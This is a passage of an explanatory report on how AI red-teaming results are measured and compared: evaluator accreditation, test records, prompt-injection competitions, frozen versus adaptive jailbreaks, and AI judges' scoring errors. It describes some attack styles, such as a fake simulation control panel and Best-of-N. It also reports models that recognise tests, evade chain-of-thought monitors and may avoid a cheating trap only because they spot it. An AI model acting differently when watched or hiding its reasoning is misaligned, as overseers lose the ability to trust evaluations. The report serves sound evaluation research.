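The standard should help a buyer avoid a company that has just added "AI" to its list of services. But nothing in Tarre's list measures how many weaknesses a company finds in a system whose weaknesses are already known, and the list doesn't include shared attack goals, a fixed number of attempts or a common judge. If Firm A hired Cyberis Reply and Firm B hired Swarmnetics, their customers would know that both testers had met CREST's requirements, but not whether the two would report the same attack success rate for the same model.

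The standard is also written from a computer security perspective, so an accredited company could be excellent at making an assistant leak files but still need outside experts to judge a model's chemistry advice.

### Who may call themselves an AI evaluator

Penetration testing is one part of a wider market for AI assurance, which includes audits, evaluations and certification. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts more than 524 companies in the British market and estimates that they contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024.

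The department considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying or registering professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting companies. It chose to start with professionals. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the roadmap's explanation that the market was too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations". Assurance companies had also told the government that they struggled to find staff with the right skills. BCS, the professional body for computing, said that a new consortium would spend its first year on a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support professional certification.

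Other certificates already existed, but UKAS had not accredited them, according to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Accreditation would help a buyer trust a certificate about how a developer manages AI, but it would not show that anyone could attack the developer's models competently. The UK government's website now lists DSIT's roadmap under the 2024 to 2026 government, so that government's successor may not carry out all of it.

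In the United States, the dispute has centred on who may check the largest developers. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, developers agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, with deadlines starting that winter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. For example, an auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or might accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

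The Next Web reported in October 2026 that evaluators would not need a licence under a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

One reason to license evaluators early is that developers choose and pay them, and may prefer those that ask for little access and find few problems. The people most exposed to a model's failures usually have no say in the choice and cannot judge the work. A licensing authority could require evaluators to declare their commercial ties and stop dishonest ones from working. By contrast, a company that CREST expels loses its accreditation but can keep selling tests. Evaluators may also learn how to make a model produce dangerous information, which is a reason to check how they store their findings. Licensing rules are harder to introduce once large companies have built their businesses without them.

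Licensing could also lock in immature methods. An authority has to decide what a competent evaluator does, and the field has no agreed best practices. An authority that borrowed its requirements from the August standard might insist on a background in penetration testing and exclude psychologists, chemists and academic groups who find other kinds of failure. Evaluators might keep using an approved attack after developers had trained their models to resist it. The first companies to qualify would have a commercial reason to defend the requirements they had met, and a small group with a better method might be unable to afford the application. Restricting the work to a few licensed companies would worsen the shortage of skilled staff, at least at first.

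The objections are strongest against a licence that prescribes methods. An authority could leave the choice of attacks to the evaluator and write rules now on conflicts of interest, confidentiality, record-keeping and the right to report unfavourable findings, because auditors in finance and computer security have long dealt with these. That would address much of Desai's complaint, but an honest evaluator can still be bad at finding weaknesses, and the authority would need some way to identify those who are.

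### A test with planted weaknesses

CREST or a licensing authority could measure applicants' skill directly by giving them a system with known weaknesses and reporting how many they find. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) describes a similar test of the scanners that check online shops for the payment card industry, using a deliberately flawed shop called BuggyCart. One scanner approved by the industry detected 17 weaknesses, while two unapproved scanners detected 16 and 7. Another scanner failed to detect that the shop sent sensitive information without encryption. The study included too few scanners to attribute the difference in detections to approval.

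They also logged every request the scanners sent. The log showed that scanners had looked for some weaknesses but failed to recognise them. A log of an AI tester's requests could similarly help an examiner tell whether the tester failed to recognise a weakness or never looked for it.

For an AI test, the examiners might build an assistant that reads email, searches company files and sends messages, then plant 20 weaknesses in it. They could let the assistant follow instructions hidden in an attachment, give it permission to delete files it only needs to read, or allow one user's conversation to leak into another's. They could also train the model to accept requests it would usually refuse if they take a particular form. Each applicant would get the same access and five days to test, and the examiners would publish how many planted weaknesses each applicant found and how many false alarms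 it raised.

The examiners would first have to check that the right attack reliably triggers each planted weakness. If an attack succeeds once in 200 attempts, a tester who thinks of it and tries it 50 times still has a 78% chance of never seeing it succeed. Counting that as a lack of skill would be unfair, so the examiners should plant weaknesses that the right attack triggers more often, or give credit for the attempt recorded in the log.

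The resulting score would be less precise than it looks. If an applicant finds 14 of 20 weaknesses and those 20 are a random sample of a larger set, its true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 46% to 88%. Suppose a rival finds 11, including two that the first applicant missed, but misses five that the first applicant found. If the two were equally skilled, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. The examiners should therefore avoid ranking companies on small differences, and use more weaknesses or several systems if they want finer distinctions.

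Two applicants with the same score may also find different weaknesses. If each finds 14 of 20, they may have as few as eight in common. Publishing results by type of weakness would help a client whose main worry is, say, hidden instructions in email. A count also ignores difficulty. In the university test, two people each submitted 13 valid findings, but Lin and colleagues scored one 67.4 for technical complexity and the other 21.8.

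A company could send its best people to the examination and less experienced ones to its clients. To prevent this, the examiners could choose whom to test at random from the staff who do the client work. They would also have to decide whether applicants may use AI. Banning it would make the test less realistic, because many companies already work with it. In CREST research cited by Tarre, 69% of penetration-testing companies used AI. One AI agent built by Lin and colleagues outscored nine of the ten professionals, and it ran on models that developers have since replaced. The examiners could allow the tools a company normally uses, list them beside its score, and have the score lapse if the company changes them substantially.

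The examination leak suggests that applicants will eventually share the answers, so each round would need a new system, which makes the test expensive. Examiners can also plant only weaknesses they already understand, so a good result shows skill at finding known types of weakness, but not necessarily at discovering new ones. If an applicant finds a weakness that nobody planted, the examiners should report it separately because other applicants may have had a different chance of finding it.

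Even a rough score would help a customer interpret Firm A's 4% and Firm B's 20%. If Firm A's testers had found 7 of the 20 planted weaknesses and Firm B's had found 16, Firm A's low rate could reflect weak testers as much as a strong model. The customer would then have good reason to ask Firm A to repeat the test with a stronger team. The customer could not correct the 4% by dividing it by the testers' detection rate, however, because natural weaknesses may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

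## Recording the system tested and the effort spent

If Firm A hires a stronger team to check its 4% rate, that team has to know what the first team attacked and how hard it tried. Otherwise the customer could credit or blame the testers for a change caused by a new filter or an extra week of work. The record below is for an invented test of Firm A's chatbot under the investment-scam threat model, which allows two people, ten working days and $1,000.

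| Item | Entry | Why a second team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and model version | 9–20 November 2026; the version of 2 November, with its identifier | An update can change how often the model refuses |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message | Full text attached | One added sentence could tell the model to refuse all financial advice |
| Filters | Version 7 on requests; none on replies | A filter can stop an attack that the model would have accepted |
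| Account safeguards | Firm A closes an account after three flagged requests; it closed four | Testers who cannot lose an account can take more risks |
| Tools | Web search; no email or code | Each tool gives attackers another way in |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; extended reasoning on | Both can change the odds on each attempt |
| Access | What a new customer gets; testers saw only the replies | Testers who see a filter's scores can adjust to them |
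| Testers | Two people, who found 9 and 11 of 20 planted weaknesses; no practice on this model | Stronger or better-prepared testers succeed more often |
| Attempts | Up to 25 on each of 100 goals; every request counts, including blocked ones | More attempts mean more chances |
| Hours | 160, including 30 of preparation | Testers with more time can write better attacks |
| Computing budget | $600 for an attacking model and $120 for six accounts | Money buys automated attempts |
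| Stopping rule | Leave a goal after one success or 25 attempts; end after ten days or when the money runs out | Testers who can stop when they like can stop at a flattering moment |

The logs belong with the record. CSET distinguishes a query log, which holds every prompt and response, from a debugging log, which can also include timing and other details of the run. Salesforce, a software company that red-teams its own AI products, advises giving every test item a unique identifier and letting many teams read the data but only a few edit it. A second team can then be sure it is using the same attacks.

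### Which system the testers attacked

A model's name is not enough to identify the system that was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of an OpenAI model's biological risks. The testers received several variants that shared a checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained model) but had different safeguards. One early variant, which lacked the separate programs that screen for biological content, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused the task all along.

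All this happened within 18 days. If the record had given only the checkpoint, nobody could have explained why one set of results had almost no refusals and another had only refusals.

Some testers want the safeguards off so they can measure what a model can do. Staff disabled the cyber safeguards for the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and they warn that the results do not describe the public product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* similarly notes that some of its hacking results came from a special level of access. These tests measure hacking ability, not resistance to attack, but a reader who missed either note would overestimate what an ordinary customer can do with the model.

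A model's settings can also affect the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in emails, files and web pages. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most of the models to avoid disadvantaging those without it, but three models kept it. When the organisers later replayed a set of attacks against Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off. A result from one model doesn't show that reasoning always helps, but the five-point gap is larger than many of the differences customers might use to choose a product.

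### How much effort the testers spent

The competition's totals show why the record has to define what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is therefore 3.2% per attempt, the measure Dziemian and colleagues use, or 12.8% per submission.

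Almost 2,000 participants in an earlier competition made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The same paper's table of average success rates lists 12.7% overall, so those averages must use a different count or weighting. A reader who compared the 12.7% with the later competition's 3.2% might conclude that AI agents had become four times as secure in eight months.

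In the 2026 competition, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They made about 12,000 attempts on Claude (roughly 320 per scenario) and 19,600 on Gemini (roughly 530 per scenario). Extra attempts raise the share of scenarios broken at least once, so they may explain a little of the gap between 35% and 100%, but hardly most of it.

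Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Another month of competition would probably have increased the total number of successes but left the rate per attempt about the same. The stopping rule therefore matters more for the total than for the rate. In the 2025 competition, ten queries were enough to bring the success rate on a selected set of attacks close to 100% for most models.

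Participants' skill was very uneven. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the families each came from a single participant. The largest family, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, contained 63 successful attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against Kimi K2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply when participants discovered attacks of this kind. Another competition with 464 different people might not include anyone who thought of them, and those two models could then look considerably safer.

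Rewards also affect what testers do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition with a top prize of $8,000, plus $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. Some people presumably spent time shortening attacks that already worked, which adds attempts without revealing new weaknesses. The human attackers also had to leave the AI assistant able to finish the user's own task, while the study's automated attacks did not, so the difference between their success rates would not show whether people or programs attack better.

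### Frozen attacks and adaptive testers

A fixed set of attacks is the easiest test to repeat, because a second team can download it, run it with the same settings and compare the results. CSET contrasts tools built around a fixed set of prompts, such as Nvidia's Garak, with flexible ones, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which require testers to supply their own data. A fixed set covers new attacks only if somebody updates it, and many of the tools CSET surveyed had no active developer.

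Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition into a fixed set and replayed it against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the least resistant by a wide margin in the competition, but in the replay attacks succeeded less often against it (45%) than against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) or Alibaba's open model Qwen3 VL (53%).

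The results of a replay depend on where the attacks came from. The replayed set included up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so models that were easy to break contributed more. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, so a set made only from those attacks would have given Claude a perfect score. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

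The researchers published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen but failed against every closed model. A company that tested its closed model on those 95 and reported an attack success rate near zero would tell its customers very little.

Attacks often failed when repeated, even on the model they had originally beaten. The researchers report that at least half of the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again, so up to half may have failed. Some decline is inevitable when success is partly random. An attack that works one time in five enters the set if it happens to succeed, then usually fails when repeated.

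Frozen sets also make newer models look more secure than they are. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may well have made the model more secure, but the set included attacks that people had written while watching Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, and nobody had yet done the same for Gemini 3 Pro. The organisers also gave each developer the attacks on its own models to support research on defences. If a developer trains its next model on those attacks, a later replay will exaggerate the improvement.

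GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently.

Adaptive testers change their attacks in response to the system in front of them, as real attackers do. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested published defences this way, using both people and programs as attackers. Dziemian and colleagues point out that such attacks have easily defeated defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. A frozen set of attacks would have missed those failures. But a second adaptive team will think of different attacks, just as ten professionals testing one university network found mostly different weaknesses. If the two teams report attack success rates of 4% and 9% for the same model, a reader cannot tell how much of the gap comes from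 skill and how much from luck.

A frozen set is therefore better for checking an update to one model. Adaptive attacks with equal effort are harder to repeat but better for ranking two models. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for static and multi-turn jailbreak tests. Reporting such results separately lets readers use each for the right purpose.

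### Secret sets, budgets and time to first success

One compromise is to keep the attacks secret and replace them regularly. The organisers of a common core of scenarios could do this with its attack goals. Dziemian and colleagues withheld most of their attacks, offered to run the full set for others on request, and hope to hold a competition with new scenarios every quarter. This slows down training against the test, but secrecy is hard to maintain when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every attack that anyone uses. Organisers could require the developer to delete those requests, or could treat each attack as public once they have sent it.

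Another compromise is to let testers adapt but fix their effort, measured in attempts, hours or money. A limit of 25 attempts favours a person who thinks for an hour before each one, while a limit of 160 hours favours a team that sends thousands of automated requests. A fixed sum of money buys more as models become cheaper. If the price of a request falls from 10 cents this year to 2.5 cents next year, $1,000 will pay for 40,000 requests instead of 10,000. Next year's test may give a fair picture of what a criminal could do by then, but a higher success rate would not show that the model had become weaker.

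A team that tests both firms' products will also learn from testing the first. Participants in the 2026 competition could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. To keep this from favouring either firm, the organisers could have half the testers start with Firm A's product and half with Firm B's.

Testers can also report how long they took to succeed, which helps compare systems when every attack eventually works and all the success rates are 100%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system the institute had tested. But the time its experts needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, reports that the time rose from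 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. It also varied by subject, with jailbreaks taking 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Time to first success is easy to understand and gives a company a rough idea of how much effort an attack would take, but it is very noisy. Suppose the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour, and teams need seven hours on average. Each team then has a 13% chance of succeeding within the first hour and a 14% chance of still trying after 14 hours. Two models could therefore be equally resistant even if one team breaks the first in an hour and another team takes 14 hours to break the second.

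Several teams would give a better estimate than one, and the organisers should count the teams that never succeed. If three of five teams succeed after 3, 6 and 11 hours and the other two give up after 40, the median is 11 hours, but leaving out the two that gave up would reduce it to 6. The organisers would also need to say whether preparation time counts, because a team that arrives with a collection of working jailbreaks may succeed in minutes after months of earlier work.

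Firms A and B would need to report more than one of these measures. If they fixed a budget of hours and money and logged the time of each success, readers could calculate both the success rate and the time to first success from the same test.

### Models that change between tests

A bank runs its own network and can tell a second team what has changed, but outsiders who test a hosted model usually cannot see changes to it or keep a copy of the version they attacked. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, covers an update to both, with new sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI's list of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, includes another update to Luna on 29 October. A record that said only "GPT-6 Luna, autumn 2026" could therefore refer to any of three versions.

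A developer can help by giving each version a permanent identifier and promising to keep that version available to testers for, say, a year. The identifier would have to cover the system prompt and filters as well as the model, since the developer can change those separately. If the developer withdraws the version, other people can still check the logs and rescore the old responses, but nobody can repeat the attack. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem if someone also keeps the software and settings.

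Testers can check for unannounced changes to the system by running the same small set of attacks at the beginning and end of a test, but this will catch only large changes. With 200 attempts and a success rate of about 10%, the two results often differ by three percentage points by chance alone, so a real change of five points could easily go unnoticed.

### Models that recognise a test

Regulators can keep a threat-led test secret from a bank's defenders, but an AI model may recognise a test without being told and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI also uses a broader term, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside its assigned task.

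OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, adds to the evidence that this problem is growing. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The two models scored about the same on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because tests are likely to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but the extra awareness might also have had little effect on the scores, and the scores alone are not enough to tell.

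A test of GPT-6 Astra shows the difficulty. OpenAI took some very hard hacking problems and placed a second flag in the surrounding test software. Capturing that flag would be cheating. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to capture it most of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. It may have left the flag alone because it recognised the trap.

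Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, according to the news site Transformer. Six days after publishing the model's system card, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, where it now says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

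Differences in test awareness could reverse a comparison between models. Suppose Firm A's model fails 10% of the time in ordinary use and 2% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured failure rate will be 3.6%. Firm B's model fails 6% of the time in ordinary use and 2% of the time when it recognises a test, but it recognises only 10% of tests, so its measured rate will be 5.6%. A customer comparing the measured rates would choose Firm A's model, which fails more often in ordinary use.

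Most of the evidence, however, comes from tests of whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative. When a model is under attack, some suspicion is desirable, because a model that refuses a request for looking like a jailbreak will also refuse a real criminal who sends it. The measured rate becomes misleading when the model reacts to something that only a test contains, such as an obviously invented company. Awareness of being tested could also make a model less careful if it treats its actions as having no real consequences. The success of the fake simulation in the 2026 competition is consistent with this, although the fake control panel may account for most of that success.

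Firm A's record therefore needs another line, such as "Signs of test recognition: 9 of 100 goals, from the model's reasoning". Firm A would probably have to fill it in, because developers do not usually show outsiders the raw reasoning. The true number could also be higher than 9, because the written reasoning may not show every case. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not remain readable in the chain of thought, and Transformer notes that GPT-6 Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did.

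Testers can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour, even without reading its reasoning, by running each attack goal twice, once with realistic emails and files and once with crude placeholders that make the test obvious. If the model refuses much more often in the crude version, the attack success rate in artificial tests is a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use. If the two refusal rates are close, either recognition makes little difference or the model recognized both versions as tests.

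## Scoring the results in the same way

A complete log shows what Firm A's testers sent and what the chatbot replied, but someone still has to decide which replies count as successful attacks and how serious they are. Since 2005, security testers have had a shared scale for rating the seriousness of weaknesses, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Experienced people often give the same weakness different scores, but most still find the scale useful.

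### How consistent CVSS scores are

FIRST, a non-profit association of incident response teams, owns CVSS. The latest version is 4.0, according to the security company Intigriti, but the main studies of its consistency used earlier versions. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about a weakness. Four concern the attack: where the attacker must be (AV), how difficult the conditions are (AC), what privileges the attacker needs (PR) and whether a victim has to do anything (UI). Three concern the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The remaining question, "scope", is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

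Each answer has a number attached. If the damage stays within the component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

For example, a browser flaw might give an attacker full control when a victim opens a malicious web page. The values for the attack are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.62, which give an exploitability of 2.84. Each kind of damage has the value 0.56, which gives an impact of 5.87. The resulting score is 8.8, which CVSS labels "high". An assessor who thinks the victim need not do anything would raise the last attack value to 0.85, which would raise the score to 9.8, or "critical".

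Such disagreements are common. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to score four weaknesses each. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, 60% chose local and 40% chose network. The official guidance classifies the Chrome attack as network and the Acrobat attack as local, because Acrobat opens a document already on the computer.

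Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Each person had scored four weaknesses, so the share of individual ratings that changed could be much lower. Even so, hiring the same assessor twice would not have guaranteed the same result.

Two earlier studies compared assessors' scores with those in the US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes a score for each weakness it lists. As Wunder and colleagues recount, Holm and Afridi (2015) surveyed 384 people using version 2 and found that 38% of their evaluations differed in severity from the database. Allodi and colleagues (2020) had 73 people score 30 weaknesses using version 3. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and professionals, but scores varied widely even among the security students and professionals.

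The errors had more to do with ambiguous questions than with the assessors' experience or knowledge of the CVSS documents. Better training might still help a little, since 30% of the 196 users had never read them.

Despite these problems, 80% of the users called CVSS useful, though 85% called it inconsistent. Even a rough score helps a company with thousands of weaknesses decide which to repair first. Assessors also record their eight answers in a short line of text beside the score. If one gives 8.8 and another 9.8, they can see that they disagree about the victim's role and discuss it. This check was much harder for the testing companies that Knowles and colleagues interviewed, because each had its own way of scoring. A common scale also let researchers measure the inconsistency and find the questions that caused it.

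### When an AI judge makes mistakes

AI red teams usually want to know first whether each attack succeeded, and they often have another AI model, the judge, decide. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge detects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

With one attempt per goal, real successes make up a share α of the results, and the judge counts TPR × α of them. Failed attacks make up the other 1 − α, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − α) by mistake. The attack success rate that testers can expect to report is therefore

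expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally safe models look different. In their example, half of the attacks on each model really succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
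| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge undercounts successful attacks on Model X and overcounts them on Model Y, so its scores show a gap of 14 percentage points between two models that fail equally often.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For Model X this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50, and for Model Y (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. The correction works only with error rates measured separately for each model. If the testers instead used the two models' average rates (a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23), they would estimate 0.38 for Model X and 0.62 for Model Y, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to about 23.

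A judge can err differently on two models because the models write differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for harmful ones, but rarely did so with other models. Some AI judges also favour text written by the model they run on. The kind of attack matters too, because adding a string of gibberish to a request may produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

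False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 3% of failed attacks. Firm A's reported success rate of 4% would then correspond to a true rate of about 1%.

Repeated attempts make this worse, because every extra response is another chance for a false positive. If Firm A's model never failed and the judge wrongly flagged one response in 600, independently each time, Firm A would still report successful attacks on about 4% of goals with 25 attempts per goal. Its testers also move to the next goal after the first apparent success, so a false positive ends the search for a real success on that goal.

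### How far judges and people disagree

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on the same 596 responses, each labelled by three people. One was a classifier trained for this purpose as part of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests and scoring tools. The other three were small general-purpose models that Gao instructed to grade the responses. The success rates below are calculated from Gao's figures.

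| Judge | Harmful responses detected | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the human raters | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3% |

A firm could therefore report a success rate of 53% or 3% for the same responses. Larger judges would probably do better, and the lowest rates may partly reflect the wording of the instructions, which Gao did not try to improve. But a reader who sees only the success rate cannot tell what kind of judge produced it.

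Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the reported rate of 8% slightly, which moves the estimate further from the truth because precision doesn't measure how many harmful responses the judge misses. Gao acknowledges this limit.

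Precision also depends on how often the model fails, so testers cannot apply the precision measured on one model to another. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in Gao's test. With the same error rates, a model that actually fails on 5% of goals would score about 20%, the same as Firm B. Multiplying that score by the precision from Gao's test, 0.835, would give 17%, while the formula with TPR and FPR would give the correct 5%.

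In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran five kinds of attack against four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. On average, four widely used judges, including the HarmBench classifier, did only slightly better than chance at separating harmful responses from harmless ones. The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the kind of harm.

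The result overstates the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to recognise. But flagged responses are the ones counted as successes in a success rate, and people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. (The corresponding percentages are swapped in the paper.) Because people labelled no unflagged responses, the study also cannot show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

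Some attacks benefited more than others from the judges' mistakes. Best-of-N, for example, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful, so it can find weaknesses in the judge as well as in the model. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses to a request before counting the attack on it as a success.

Using two AI judges is a weak safeguard if they make the same mistakes. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) tested an attack that draws long, scholarly answers from a model. Different AI judges agreed closely but consistently gave higher success rates than human raters. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the attack's measured success rate against GPT-5 was 90%. It fell to 70%, within five points of the human figure, when a separate step first extracted the harmful claims from each answer.

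### Mistakes and differences of policy

People also disagree about what a judge should count as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues told their raters to label a response harmful if the model tried to comply, even if it wrote malicious code that would not run. Another team might count only code that works, so the two teams would label the same broken code differently without either making a mistake.

Company policies create similar differences. In a post on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it aims to block requests to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness), even from security professionals who need them, until it can better identify legitimate users. It does not try to stop the model from revealing its system prompt, because it publishes those prompts. A company that kept its system prompt secret might count the same disclosure as a successful attack.

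Suppose Firms A and B each test their model on the same 100 harmful requests about hacking, 20 of which ask for working exploits. Firm A forbids exploits and Firm B allows them. Firm A's model complies with three of the exploit requests and one of the other 80, while Firm B's model complies with 15 of the exploit requests and five of the others.

| Criteria | Firm A's model | Firm B's model |
|---|---|---|
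| Exploits count as harmful | 4 of 100 (4%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Exploits are acceptable, so those requests drop out | 1 of 80 (1%) | 5 of 80 (6%) |

If each firm applied its own policy, Firm A would report 4% and Firm B 6%. A customer would think the two models were almost equally safe, although Firm A's model does better under either policy.

Correcting for judge error can't remove this difference, because TPR and FPR are undefined until someone decides what counts as a success. To separate the two problems, the firms could have a panel of raters judge the same responses under Firm A's policy, then under Firm B's. If the raters agree under each policy but their verdicts change between policies, the firms disagree about policy. If the raters disagree while applying the same policy, either its wording is vague or someone has made a mistake, and discussing the disputed responses should show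 which.

This matters most for contested subjects such as political persuasion, the topic of the borderline requests in *JailbreakRadar*. The firms can publish a useful comparison without settling the political argument. They can report each model's rate under both policies and let customers choose the policy closer to their own view.

### What the firms could do about it

A shared written rubric deals with differences in definition. It should include examples close to the line, such as a phishing email with a placeholder where the link would go. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses one rubric for both its ordinary safety test and its jailbreak test, so it can measure how much a model's score falls under attack. According to MLCommons, all 39 models it tested scored lower under attack than on the ordinary test. But a judge can still apply a rubric more accurately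 to one model than to another, and the CVSS studies suggest that careful people will read the same sentence differently.

To correct for those errors, the firms need a calibration set for each model, which is a sample of its responses labelled by people. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which introduces a jailbreak method, reports such a check on 279 responses. The judge detected 104 of 122 violations (85%) and wrongly flagged 15 of 157 acceptable responses (10%). After allowing for these errors, the paper estimates that the true success rate is between 68% and 73%. This range looks too narrow, because with so few labels the judge's detection rate is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. A standard calculation that accounts for this uncertainty gives a range of roughly 64% to 77%.

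Checking the judge takes a much larger sample when success rates are low. If people check 50 failed attacks and find that the judge flagged none, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 6%, which is more than Firm A's entire 4% success rate. They would need about 300 such responses without an error to show that the rate was below 1%. The sample must also come from the attacks used in the test and include responses that the judge rejected, so that people can estimate how many successes it missed. For a test of 100 goals with one attempt each, scoring every response by hand would be simpler.

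Human labels are only as good as the raters, so at least two people should label each response independently. Researchers often summarise their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

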